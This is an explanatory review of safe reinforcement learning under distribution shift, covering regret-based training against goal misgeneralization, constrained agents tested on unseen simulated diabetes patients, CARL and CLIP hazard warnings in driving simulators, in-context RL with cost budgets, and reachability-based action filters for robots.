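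Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the coin is away from the end in 1% of training levels. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops when the average return is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may produce this agent, which can lose almost all of the possible return when the coin is always elsewhere. An adversary would show the agent only levels with a moved coin, where its regret could be close to 1, so training could not stop with this agent.

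The researchers prove that training on the average allows goal misgeneralization if the informative levels are rare enough. They also prove that a policy within a small margin ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is within ε of the best return on any distribution of the same levels. The second theorem, in its basic form, assumes that the agent can see everything about its level.

Their experiments compared domain randomisation with two adversaries. PLR stores high-regret levels and replays them. ACCEL does the same but also edits the stored levels to make similar ones. Both have to estimate regret, usually by treating the highest return achieved so far in a level as the best possible return. The team also tested an ideal version that calculates the best possible return exactly.

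In the maze game where the cheese was usually in one corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were informative, while domain randomisation needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three games at every share of informative levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

Practical estimates of regret were less reliable. In a game with keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. Agents rarely achieved a high return by chance in the informative levels, so the estimate understated their regret. When no informative levels existed, the adversary could not find any unless the researchers let ACCEL create them through its edits.

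The experiments measured return in games about finding cheese and opening chests, so they don't show how often agents fail catastrophically. An agent with low regret can also be unsafe. In the earlier shortcut example, reaching the goal is worth +1, entering lava −1 and waiting 0. Waiting has a regret of 1 if the shortcut is safe, and taking the shortcut has a regret of 1 if it leads into lava. An agent that can't tell which is true minimizes its worst-case regret by taking the shortcut half the time. With a lava penalty of c, it takes the shortcut with probability 1/(1 + c), which is 1% for a penalty of 99.

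The method thus depends on a reward function that already penalizes catastrophes heavily enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels and that the agent can train there. They suggest that dangers no one can simulate before deployment may require other approaches, such as an agent that asks an expert when a situation is unfamiliar.

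## Constrained agents on unseen patients in blood-glucose simulators

A designer who penalises harm in the reward has to guess how large the penalty should be. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set a limit on expected harm, and the training algorithm adjusts the penalty to meet it. But the limit applies only to the environments used in training. In a 2026 test on simulated patients with diabetes, seven of eight constrained algorithms controlled blood glucose clearly worse in new patients than in the patients they had trained on. Adding an action filter that forecasts glucose recovered much of the loss for some of the algorithms. The test did not count catastrophes, and a 2020 study that did counted them mostly in patients the agents had trained on.

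### How training finds the penalty

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds two things to an ordinary Markov decision process: a cost C, which the agent receives separately from the reward R, and a limit d. The agent has to

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where γ is the discount factor and the sums run over the steps t of an episode.

Many algorithms turn the limit into a penalty by means of a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which sets how much reward one unit of cost is worth. If J_R(π) and J_C(π) are the expected total reward and cost of policy π, the agent maximises

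J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

and in the simplest version the algorithm updates the multiplier after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d))

Suppose the limit is 100, the step size η is 0.035 and the agent's average cost is 140. Then λ rises by 1.4. It keeps rising until the agent gains more by avoiding cost than it loses in reward. Once the average cost is below 100, λ falls again, so the agent does not become more cautious than the limit requires.

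PPO-Lagrangian combines this multiplier with PPO. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) instead builds an approximation of the cost limit into each update of the policy.

### Why the limit covers only the training patients

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues adapt the Lagrangian method to insulin delivery and describe the result as constraint satisfaction "in expectation". This limits only the average constraint cost, so low costs with most training patients can offset a very high cost with one.

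The expectation also depends on how the training patients' bodies respond to insulin. People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin and have to take it. Too little leaves blood glucose high, which damages health over the years, while too much can cause a coma or death within hours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) lists dosing parameters for 30 virtual patients. By these figures, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by about 36 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) in the first adult and by about 53 in the fourth. An agent that has learned to give three units at 200 mg/dL would bring the first adult down to about 93, which is healthy, and the fourth to about 40, which is below the threshold of 54 for severe hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose).

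The Lagrangian method does not correct this at test time. The multiplier influences the policy only during training, and without further learning, neither the multiplier nor the policy changes when the new patient's costs are higher.

### Eight algorithms, one training patient each

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* measures how much blood-glucose control worsens on unseen patients. Its simulator covers type 1 diabetes and type 2 diabetes with and without an insulin pump. In type 2 diabetes, the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. Every five minutes, the agent can recommend a dose of insulin, a meal or both. It receives glucose readings and recent insulin and meals, but not the patient's physiology.

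For each type of diabetes and each age group (children, adolescents and adults), the researchers trained a policy on one virtual patient and tested it on nine others. They repeated this with three random seeds for each of the eight algorithms. Training episodes lasted one day, and test episodes lasted seven days. The main measure was time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

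| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, unseen patients | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

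A ten-point loss in time in range is about two and a half hours a day. PCPO has no gap between training and unseen patients because it never learned the task. The other seven algorithms all met both of the researchers' clinical targets on the training patients, and all missed both on the unseen patients. The targets were a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. The risk index is an average that gives dangerous readings more weight.

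The gap appeared even though the simulator already has some safeguards. It blocks insulin when the glucose reading is below 70, enforces a pause between doses, and scales the maximum dose to the patient.

Training on one patient is the extreme case of too little variety, so the result does not show that constraints themselves generalise badly. The game benchmarks suggest that more training patients would narrow the gap, but the researchers did not test this. They chose a single patient to represent a clinic with scarce data. Some of the nine unseen patients may also have blood glucose that is harder for any agent to control. Training a separate agent on each of them would show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity. The researchers report clinical measures instead of the training cost, so their table does not show whether the expected cost exceeded its limit.

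### A filter that forecasts glucose

Low glucose is often a delayed catastrophe. Insulin keeps working long after the injection, and several doses in a row, each harmless alone, can add up to a dangerous fall. The researchers therefore added an action filter that looks ahead:

1. The filter takes the insulin doses that the policy rates most probable and pairs each with every possible meal size.
2. For each pair, a learned model forecasts the patient's glucose.
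3. The filter flags a pair if the lowest forecast value is below 80 mg/dL or the highest is above an upper threshold set somewhat under 180. These thresholds are stricter than the clinical limits of 70 and 180 to leave room for forecasting errors.
4. The filter lowers the probability of every flagged pair and rescales the rest.

Fixed rules supplement the forecast. Below 60 mg/dL, the filter pushes the agent towards 15 grams of fast carbohydrates and away from insulin. Between 70 and 180, it discourages large doses. Between 60 and 80, the researchers turned off the forecast check because small errors there led to repeated, unnecessary corrections.

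The filter helped most in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where it raised time in range by 14.2 percentage points to 93.0% for PPO-Lagrangian and by 13.5 points to 95.1% for CPO. In type 1 diabetes, the largest gain was 8.1 points, and CUP and PCPO got very slightly worse. The eight type 1 changes in the paper's table average 4.5 points. The paper reports an average gain of 6.1 points, which is about the average for the six algorithms that improved.

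In patients with type 2 diabetes and no pump, the filter raised the time in range of all eight algorithms, but by less than one point for RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. For these two and PPO-Lagrangian, it also made glucose more variable, raising the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) by 4.4 to 5.5 points. The researchers think this happens because rescue meals raise glucose suddenly. The event rates fit this explanation. With PPO-Lagrangian, the rate of low-glucose events fell from 17.4% to 9.4%, while that of high-glucose events rose from 0.3% to 1.8%. This is usually an improvement, because low glucose is more dangerous than high glucose in the short term.

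With the seven better algorithms, the filter intervened in roughly 30% of decisions, and the evaluation took 33 to 41 times as long. This slowdown may be acceptable when decisions are five minutes apart, but it would be a serious problem in a car.

### Simple rules prevented more lows

For comparison, the researchers built a filter without forecasts, modelled on the safety features of commercial insulin pumps. Below 70 mg/dL, it forces a rescue meal and blocks insulin. Below 100 and falling, it blocks insulin. Above 250, it forces a correction dose unless a lot of insulin is still active. These are its results for two algorithms on unseen patients with type 1 diabetes:

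| | No filter | Rule-based filter | Forecasting filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, time in range | 81.7% | 82.7% | 86.9% |
| CPO, low-glucose events | 12.4% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| CPO, high-glucose events | 0.3% | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, time in range | 78.7% | 73.2% | 85.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, low-glucose events | 13.3% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, high-glucose events | 2.0% | 14.2% | 2.4% |

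The rule-based filter reacts to the current glucose reading and tends to overshoot. A forced dose can push glucose too low, the filter then forces a meal, and the meal pushes glucose too high again. The risk index got worse for both algorithms, rising from 5.5 to 9.4 for PPO-Lagrangian.

But which filter is safer depends on what counts as a catastrophe. With all eight algorithms, the rule-based filter had fewer low-glucose events in type 1 diabetes than the forecasting filter. Someone who cares most about preventing lows might prefer it despite its poor average control. The tables don't show which filter is safer, because they count every fall below 70 without separating out the severe ones below 54.

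The rules can also do better than the forecasting filter when the agent's policy is bad, because the actions they force don't depend on the policy. The filter only reweights the actions the policy proposes, so it cannot do much for a policy like PCPO's.

### What the filter's guarantee assumes

The researchers prove a guarantee for the forecasting filter. Suppose that, with a probability of at least 1 − α, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than ε within its horizon. If the filter permits only actions whose lowest forecast is at least 70 + ε, then

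P(glucose stays at or above 70) ≥ 1 − α

over that horizon. The proof is short. With ε = 10, a permitted action has a forecast of at least 80 throughout, and a forecast that is at most 10 too high means that the true value is at least 70.

All the difficulty is in the assumption, which has to hold for the new patient. The researchers chose the margin of 10 as roughly twice the forecaster's typical error, and in their main comparison the mean absolute error was only 2.8 mg/dL. A separate analysis on what they call the unseen test set gives much larger errors:

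| Mean forecast error, mg/dL | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 30.0 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| Type 2 with pump | 20.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Type 2 without pump | 19.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

The mean error exceeds the margin in five of the nine groups. Some of these errors are underestimates, which do not matter for this theorem. But if nearly all of them were underestimates, the corresponding guarantee against high glucose would fail instead. For children with type 1 diabetes, the two guarantees seem unlikely to both hold with a small α.

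The filter that the researchers tested also differs from the one in the theorem, because it makes flagged actions less likely instead of forbidding them. It adds a penalty of −5, −10 or −15 to a flagged action's log-probability. A penalty of −5 multiplies the action's weight by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. If the policy gives a risky dose a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%, the risky dose ends up at about 6%. If the policy gives the risky dose 99.9%, it ends up at 87%. A penalty of −15 would reduce that to 0.03%, so the protection depends heavily on the penalty, which the researchers chose separately for each algorithm. The filter applies the forecast check only to the policy's top few doses.

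Even with a perfect implementation, the guarantee would apply only to individual decisions. At one decision every five minutes, a week contains 2,016 decisions, so with α = 1% the theorem would allow about 20 of them to be followed by a fall in blood glucose below 70.

A filter could instead widen its margin when the forecast is uncertain. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) do this in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*. They use conformal calibration to set the margin from the size of past forecasting errors, and reduce or reject doses based on that margin. This makes the assumption easier to check, but the calibration still depends on past errors being similar to those on the new patient.

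### Whether the forecaster had seen the test patients

The agents met the nine test patients without any data about them, but the forecaster did not. It produces several basic glucose curves and adds them up with weights that it fits to the patient's own recent readings:

w* = argmin over w of ‖Gw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here G contains the basic curves for past periods, y contains the glucose changes that actually followed, and λ keeps the weights small (it is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier). A real device could fit the weights the same way after observing a patient for a while, so this is a legitimate use of data. However, it gives the filtered agent information that the unfiltered agent lacks.

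The source of the basic curves matters more. The researchers trained the forecaster on 15 days of simulated data per group and evaluated it on 5 other days, but the paper does not specify which patients the data came from. If they included patients 2 to 10, those patients were not unseen for the filter. Fitting the weights to the individual reduced the forecast error by only 1% to 10% compared with fixed weights, so most of the forecaster's accuracy comes from its shared training. The fixed weights were also averages over the test patients. A fairer comparison would train the forecaster on patient 1 alone, or let the agent train on every patient the forecaster had.

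The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In a later stress test, simulated patients followed only some of the recommendations. The filter's gain for PPO-Lagrangian, averaged over the three types of diabetes, fell only slightly, from 5.6 points with full compliance to 5.0 when patients accepted half of the recommendations. But the gain with full compliance should resemble the main results, which average 8.9 points, and the paper does not explain the difference. The researchers also chose the penalty with the best time in range for each test condition, which tends to overstate the filter's benefit.

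### Counting catastrophic failures directly

In 2020, Fox and colleagues counted catastrophic failures among agents trained without a formal cost constraint. They trained a separate agent for each of the 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using soft actor-critic, an algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. They counted a ten-day run as a catastrophic failure if glucose fell below 5 mg/dL. Across 9,000 test runs, agents trained from scratch failed in 0.07% and a conventional controller in 0.12%. Unlike real people, the simulated patients could not eat in response to low glucose, so real failures might be rarer.

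Several measures lay behind the low rate:

| Measure | Failure rate without it | Failure rate with it | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large penalty for ending an episode in a dangerous state | 4.2% | 0.2% | 6 |
| New random seed for every training episode | 2.05% | 0.15% | 7 |
| Half of the network's output range means "no insulin" | 6.6% | 0% | 1 |

The penalty worked so well because the original reward was faulty. The reward was the negative of a risk score, so it could never be positive, and an episode ended when glucose became extreme. At a constant 70 mg/dL the agent lost 25 points per step, or 2,500 in total with the discount factor of 0.99. It would have lost fewer points by killing the patient at once. A penalty of 100,000 removed this incentive. But one adolescent's glucose stayed below the upper cut-off of 1,000 for ten days without any insulin, so the agent learned never to give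 insulin. This avoided the penalty but left glucose too high 97% of the time.

The choice of saved agent version had an even larger effect. Almost half of the runs failed with the version from the end of training, and nearly a fifth failed with the version that had the lowest risk in validation runs. The researchers got the 0.07% failure rate by first discarding every version that had let glucose fall below 30 during validation.

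Such rare failures are easy to miss. Agents that started from another patient's network and then trained on their own patient failed in 20 of 9,000 runs, but none of these failures occurred in the first five test seeds, which covered more than 12 years of simulated time. If runs were independent, five seeds would contain no failures about 37% of the time.

These tests used new random seeds for meals and sensor noise but the same patients as in training, so these are same-distribution tests. The gain from varied seeds therefore comes from more varied days for the same patient. The failure rates don't measure how the agents would do on a patient who responds differently to insulin.

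Before the further training, Fox and colleagues also tested the transferred networks on new patients, using no data from each patient except a basic insulin rate that scaled the doses. Glucose control was worse than after training, with a median risk of 10.3 compared with 6.8, but there were no catastrophic failures. The catastrophic failure rate rose to 0.5% early in the further training and ended at 0.22%, possibly because the agents learned to treat more aggressively. Worse average control in a new patient therefore need not mean more catastrophic failures, so the time in range that the forecasting filter recovered is only indirect evidence that it prevents them.

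## Risk prediction and adaptation in driving and control simulators

The constrained agents in the diabetes test could not adjust to a new patient. In driving and control simulators, researchers have given agents predictions of danger and, in most cases, let them adapt over several episodes. CARL, a method from 2020, hit the road edge less often than competing methods when driving cars wider than any it had trained on. An action filter from 2026 lowered the average cost of unsafe events in all five environments tested, though by only 1% or 2% in two of them. Hazard warnings from a vision-language model clearly lowered the catastrophe rate at only one of three difficulty levels in a driving simulator, and even that result is uncertain.

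### CARL: planning around predicted catastrophes

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) presents CARL, which is designed to act cautiously in a new environment, much as a person driving a rental car for the first time goes slowly until she knows how it handles. CARL trains in varied source environments where accidents do no harm, then continues learning in a target environment where a catastrophe ends the episode.

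CARL has no policy network. It learns to predict what its actions will lead to, and plans with these predictions:

1. For each training episode, the simulator picks a source environment at random, such as a car of a certain width, without telling the agent which one it is.
2. An ensemble of three or five networks learns to predict the next state and the probability that it is catastrophic.
3. In the target environment, a planner generates many action sequences and uses the networks to simulate each one for the next 8 to 25 steps.
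4. The planner scores the sequences, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again from the new state.
5. The networks continue training on the new experience together with the old data.

The score of an action sequence A is

R_λ(A) = R(A) − λ g(A)

where R(A) is the average predicted reward. For each planned step, the planner calculates the share of networks that put the probability of a catastrophe above 0.5, and g(A) is the sum of these shares. The researchers set λ to 10,000 times the number of networks, so one network's warning about one step costs 10,000 points. Reaching the goal in their driving task earns a bonus of only 100. In effect, the planner first looks for the sequences with the fewest warnings and considers the reward only to choose among them.

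A second version scores each sequence by the worse half of its predicted rewards, assuming that catastrophes usually come with low rewards. This version needs no examples of catastrophes.

The team tested both versions on four tasks:

| Task | Source environments | Most distant target | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole length 0.4 to 0.8 | Length 2.5 | Pole falls below the cart, or cart leaves the rail |
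| Driving around a corner | Car width 0.05 to 0.10 | Width 0.20 | Car touches the road edge |
| Running with a disabled joint | Other joints disabled | Front foot disabled | Head touches the ground |
| Rotating two balls in a robotic hand | Ball size 0.026 to 0.027 | Size 0.029 | Hand drops a ball |

The most informative baseline is CARL's planner without the caution, which also continues learning in the target environment. The second, RARL, trains an agent against an adversary that disturbs it, with up to 20 times as many training episodes as CARL. The third combines PPO with MAML, which searches for starting weights that adapt quickly to a new task. This baseline had 1,500 times as many training episodes as CARL.

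In the widest car, the other methods hit the road edge in nearly every round of adaptation. CARL hit it much less often and was the only method that made the turn. It drove more slowly, swung wider, and sometimes backed up to complete the turn. With the front foot disabled, CARL had the fewest catastrophes and a reward of about 1,400, compared with nearly 1,200 for the planner without caution. It also dropped the balls less often than that planner at all six sizes tested.

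These results are for the version that predicts catastrophes. The version that uses only reward dropped the balls more often than the planner without caution, and its reward in the running task was only about 750. Low predicted reward was therefore a poor substitute for an explicit definition of catastrophe.

### How adaptation differs from a single test episode

Kenton and colleagues gave their agents one episode in each held-out grid and no chance to learn from it. CARL gets several episodes in the same target environment, so it can learn from a crash in one how to avoid crashing in the next. CARL's setup is a reasonable test for a robot that can survive a few accidents, but it is less informative about cases where the first accident is unacceptable.

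Zhang and colleagues plot cumulative failures, averaged over ten training runs. In the cart and car tasks, they run five trials at each of six points, the first before any adaptation, so the maximum is 30 failures. In the ball task, the maximum is 450. A total of 15 out of 30 could come from an agent that fails every trial at the first three points and then learns to be safe, or from one that fails half of its trials throughout and never improves.

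Some of CARL's advantage does not depend on learning in the target environment. From the start, it had higher rewards than the planner without caution in the most distant cart, car and ball tasks. On a straight road, the centre of a car must stay at least half the car's width from the edge, a distance of 0.05 for the widest training car and 0.10 for the widest test car. The car result is therefore not easy to explain, because even perfect predictions for the training cars would allow positions in which the test car touches the edge. CARL's slow, wide turns probably gave it some of the extra room, and further training may have provided the rest.

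More caution did not always help. Lowering the threshold for a network's warning from 0.5 to 0.25 often made the car refuse to turn, and it sometimes ran into edges it had not encountered in training. The wider cars had the most collisions at a threshold of 0.75.

SBSRL (2026) is stricter and enforces safety constraints jointly across a set of sampled dynamics models. If a manoeuvre is safe in four of five sampled models but crashes in the fifth, a 25% limit on average risk would allow it, but a joint constraint would rule it out. CARL's huge penalty has nearly the same effect as long as some plan has no warnings. If every plan has warnings, CARL takes the one with the fewest, whereas an agent with a joint constraint needs a fallback because no plan satisfies the constraint.

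### Hazard warnings from a vision-language model

CARL has to learn to recognize danger from its own experience. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming instead used CLIP, an existing network that measures how well an image matches a written description. They left CLIP's weights unchanged and had it compare each camera image with four descriptions of danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The average similarity gives a warning score between 0 and 1.

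They added this score to the way PPO-Lagrangian updates its multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.035 (J_C − 25) + 0.01 (c − 0.5))

J_C is the average episode cost, 25 is its limit, and c is the average warning score in that round of training. The score is meant to rise before a collision, so the multiplier can grow before there have been many collisions. The agent also gets a small bonus for images that match descriptions of safe driving, and the full method gives less weight to images with ambiguous CLIP scores. The policy does not receive the warnings as input, so they can help in a new environment only through what the agent learned in training.

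The table shows the catastrophe rates of PPO-Lagrangian and the full method. An episode counts as a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100.

| Test | Trained agents (baseline / full method) | Baseline | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 / 3 | 30% | 35% |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 / 5 | 41% | 26% |
| MetaDrive Hard | 5 / 5 | 33% | 31% |
| Bullet Safety-Gym, car | 6 / 6 | 7.5% | 5.0% |
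| FormulaOne racing, hardest level | 2 / 5 | 2% | 8% |

According to the paper, only the 15-point reduction in catastrophe rate on MetaDrive Medium is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 5 to 26 points. This interval treats the 100 episodes per method as independent, but they come from only five agents. The baseline agents had catastrophe rates of 15%, 25%, 45%, 60% and 60%, and those trained with the full method had rates of 15%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 40%. The spread between agents gives a standard error of about 10.5 points for the difference, and a 95% interval from a reduction of about 40 points to an increase of about 10.

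It is also unclear how new the test maps were. Before Tetteh and Fleming corrected the seed leak described earlier, both methods had catastrophe rates of around 40%. The table reports rates from after the correction, but the corrected seeds still produced scenarios that were in the training pool.

### Whether the warnings caused the improvement

The warning term in the formula is very small. On MetaDrive Hard, the average score was about 0.60 for all five agents, so the term adds 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 per update, as much as an average cost 0.03 above the limit would add. Because the score hardly varied between agents, the term works more like a slightly lower cost limit than a warning about a particular situation.

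On the hardest FormulaOne level, the average training cost was 40.7 without the warning term and 40.2 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Giving less weight to ambiguous images lowered the cost to 22.5 but also halved the return. The MetaDrive comparison introduced the warnings, the bonus and the weighting together, so it cannot show which of them, if any, made the difference.

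The baseline had a catastrophe rate of only 2% in FormulaOne because its cars barely moved, and its average return on the test maps was 0.10. The paper presents the full method as the only one that combines safety with real progress, but the full method's return on those maps was just 0.07. Its training return was about 32, which may come mostly from the bonus. With 1,000 steps per episode, a bonus weight of 0.1 and CLIP similarity scores around 0.6, the bonus would add about 60 points per episode. The version without the weighting had a training return of 64, while ordinary PPO without the bonus had less than 2.

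### Adapting without changing the network

CARL's networks change during adaptation, so an agent checked before deployment might need to be checked again. In-context reinforcement learning avoids this by keeping the network's weights fixed. The network adapts by using a record of what has happened so far in the new environment to choose better actions.

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added a safety limit to this approach. Their method, SCARED, uses a transformer, a type of network suited to long sequences. It reads the states, actions, rewards and costs of the current and earlier episodes. Another input is the cost budget left for the current episode, which the user sets at the start. The goal is to

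maximise E[ Σ G(τₖ) ] subject to E[ C(τₖ) ] ≤ δ for every episode k

where G(τₖ) and C(τₖ) are the total reward and cost of episode k, and δ is the budget. Because the limit applies to every episode, the agent cannot make up for a reckless first episode by being careful later. But as in the diabetes test, training enforces this limit only on average and only in the training environments.

A standard Lagrangian method needs a separate multiplier for each episode, and this made training unstable. With a single multiplier, the agent would also be penalized for costs in episodes that were within budget. SCARED uses one multiplier but applies the penalty only to episodes that exceed the budget.

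The experiments tested two kinds of generalisation. The first was to a structural shift, using a nine-by-nine grid with 25 obstacles and two similar tasks with simulated robots called Point and Car. The agent sensed its own position or movement but not the goal or the obstacles. Goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre of the map in training and mostly near the edges in testing. The second was to unseen tasks of the same kind, in which two simulated walking bodies, HalfCheetah and Ant, had to move at target speeds that were absent from training but came from the same range.

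The structural shift is moderate. Moeini and colleagues prove that the training and test layouts become completely separate as a parameter α goes to infinity, but their experiments used α = 0.5. At this value, a cell four steps from the centre is about seven times less likely than the central cell to be chosen for an obstacle in training, and about seven times more likely in the test. The agent had therefore seen some obstacles near the edges during training.

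SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over successive episodes, both after the structural shift and at the unseen speeds. Nearly all its episodes stayed within the cost budget, and its return was higher when the budget was larger. A transformer that imitated the learning histories of PPO-Lagrangian agents did fairly well in the shifted grid, but its costs did not fall in the shifted robot tasks and rose for Ant. SafeMeta, which does update its weights at test time, achieved high returns at the unseen speeds but did not reduce its violations.

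The agents in the shifted tasks can find an obstacle only by hitting it. Each hit carries a penalty of 1 and the episode continues, so an agent can remember the location and avoid it next time.

### A filter that checks actions against the budget

SCARED takes the remaining budget into account, but nothing prevents it from choosing an action that is likely to exceed it. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added an action filter. During training, an ensemble of networks learns to predict the total future cost of each action from the agent's history. At test time, the filter takes the highest of these predictions, Q, compares it with the remaining budget B, and multiplies the action's weight by

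exp(−max(0, Q − B))

An action keeps its full weight if its predicted cost is within the remaining budget. If the remaining budget is 2 and the predicted cost is 5, the action keeps e⁻³, or 5%, of its weight. In the robot tasks, the filter chooses among eight actions sampled from SCARED's policy.

The next table compares SCARED with and without the filter, averaged over a range of budgets.

| Environment | Kind of test | Change in return | Change in average cost |
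|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Structural shift | +54% | −44% |
| Point | Structural shift | +36% | −2% |
| Car | Structural shift | +10% | −1% |
| Ant | Unseen speeds | +31% | −74% |
| HalfCheetah | Unseen speeds | −39% | −81% |

On unseen tasks of the same kind, the filter greatly reduced costs, but in HalfCheetah it also reduced the return substantially. The researchers suggest that the filter may have been too cautious in HalfCheetah because its learned model had its largest prediction errors there.

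After the structural shift, the return rose in all three environments, but the average cost fell substantially only in the grid. The paper reports cost reductions of 25% for Point and 20% for Car, but these figures exclude the first episodes, in which the filtered agent had higher costs than SCARED alone. Those episodes matter most when a failure would be catastrophic, although a bad start may be acceptable when an obstacle merely slows a robot down.

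The filter's strength also depends on the scale of the costs. If a catastrophe costs 1 and the remaining budget is 0, even an action that is certain to cause it keeps e⁻¹, or 37%, of its weight. A designer could assign a larger cost or use the stricter version of the filter, which allows only actions predicted to stay within budget. If there are none, it picks the action with the lowest predicted cost. The two versions performed similarly in most of the environments.

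Kwon and colleagues prove that the filter's safety margin, B − Q for the chosen action, can shrink in one step by no more than the errors of its cost predictions and of its model:

next margin ≥ current margin − cost prediction error − L × model error

L measures how much the predicted cost changes when the state changes slightly. The next margin is the margin of the best action available at the next step. The result does not guarantee the agent's safety, because the filter may still select an action with a negative margin, and the errors may be large in a new environment.

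### Where the gains disappear

The gains were clearest where the agent could predict the danger some steps ahead or survive its first mistakes, and small or absent where it could do neither. CARL had time to slow down before the corner, and SCARED could hit an obstacle and continue.

MetaDrive Hard has roundabouts and intersections where another car may become visible only when it is too late to avoid a collision. Tetteh and Fleming give this as one reason why their method hardly helped there. They also blame the multiplier, whose final value ranged from 0.10 to 0.93 across the five agents. The agent that ended at 0.10 had a catastrophe rate of 55%. When they repeated the training with a higher starting multiplier, the average rate fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be due to chance. The agent that had ended at 0.10 now ended at 1.57 and still had a rate of 55%, so a low multiplier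 was probably not its main problem.

CARL's benefit also depends on the size of the shift. On cart and car tasks within the training range, CARL did slightly worse than the planner without caution, which already had few catastrophes there. CARL's advantage grew as the poles became longer and the cars wider. But with poles of length 1.5 or more, nearly every method failed in every episode, and CARL mostly just delayed the fall.

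Budgets close to zero were the hardest for the Q-barrier filter, because even a small prediction error could cause the agent to exceed the limit. A designer who wants no catastrophes would have to set such a budget. In the shifted grid, no filter could reliably keep within it while the agent looked for the goal, because the agent cannot know where the obstacles are before it hits them.

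## Robot experiments with learned action filters

SCARED's action filter compares an action's predicted harm with a limit. That suits harms that add up, but a robot that drops a glass or knocks over a tower has failed after one mistake. Robotics researchers therefore often train filters to predict whether the robot can still avoid failure. In a simulated task with stacked blocks, such a filter cut the failure rate from 41% to 30%, and to 20% when it also treated unfamiliar situations as dangerous. A four-legged robot with a related filter collided in 4 of 30 trials in real rooms that were new to it, compared with 10 and 17 for two other methods. Most hardware tests are no larger than this, and few change the surroundings much.

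### Whether failure is still avoidable

A blocker that checks only one step ahead cannot stop a delayed catastrophe. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from control theory, addresses this by computing all the states that lead to a later failure, so that a filter can keep the system out of them (*Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, 2025).

The method starts from a safety margin ℓ(s), which is negative if state s is a failure. For a car near a cliff, the margin could be the distance to the edge. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the car will have from now on if it does its best to stay safe:

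V(s) = min( ℓ(s), max V(f(s, a)) )

Here f(s, a) is the next state after action a, and the maximum is over all actions. This is the safety Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation adds up rewards, so a later reward can make up for an accident. In the safety version, one negative margin makes the value negative, whatever happens afterwards.

Suppose the car is 4 metres from the cliff and moving at 3 metres per step, and braking lowers its speed by 1 metre per step before each move. If the car brakes now, it moves 2 metres, then 1, and stops 1 metre from the edge, so V is 1. If it keeps its speed for one more step, it will still be on the road, 1 metre from the edge. But it will then move 3 more metres even with full braking, so the value of that state is −2. A one-step blocker would allow the car to keep its speed, but a filter that uses V would not.

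The filter predicts the next state s′ that would follow the agent's action and applies this rule:

- if V(s′) > δ, carry out the agent's action
- otherwise, carry out the action of a fallback policy, which chooses the action with the highest safety value.

The number δ is a small margin for error. The fallback policy takes over only when necessary, so the agent is otherwise free to pursue its task.

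For a robot that sees through cameras, there are far too many states to compute V exactly. Researchers then approximate it by reinforcement learning, with a discounted equation:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min( ℓ(s), max V(f(s, a)) )

A low γ makes the value depend mostly on the current margin. As γ approaches 1, the equation approaches the original one, so researchers often raise γ gradually during training.

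### Filters computed from a known model

A designer who knows exactly how a system moves and which states are failures can compute a filter with a formal guarantee. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software translates a small gridworld with lava and a slippery floor into a mathematical model, then calculates the agent's lowest achievable probability of ever entering the lava. This calculation runs once, before training, and the filter uses a threshold on the probability to decide which actions to allow. If the designer knows only the limits of a disturbance, such as the strongest possible wind, a worst-case version of reachability analysis assumes that the disturbance always has the most harmful effect possible.

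Such a filter protects the agent even in parts of the grid the agent has never visited, because the calculation covers every state in the model. But it works only for the grid the model describes, so if someone moves the lava, the designer has to rebuild the model and recompute the filter.

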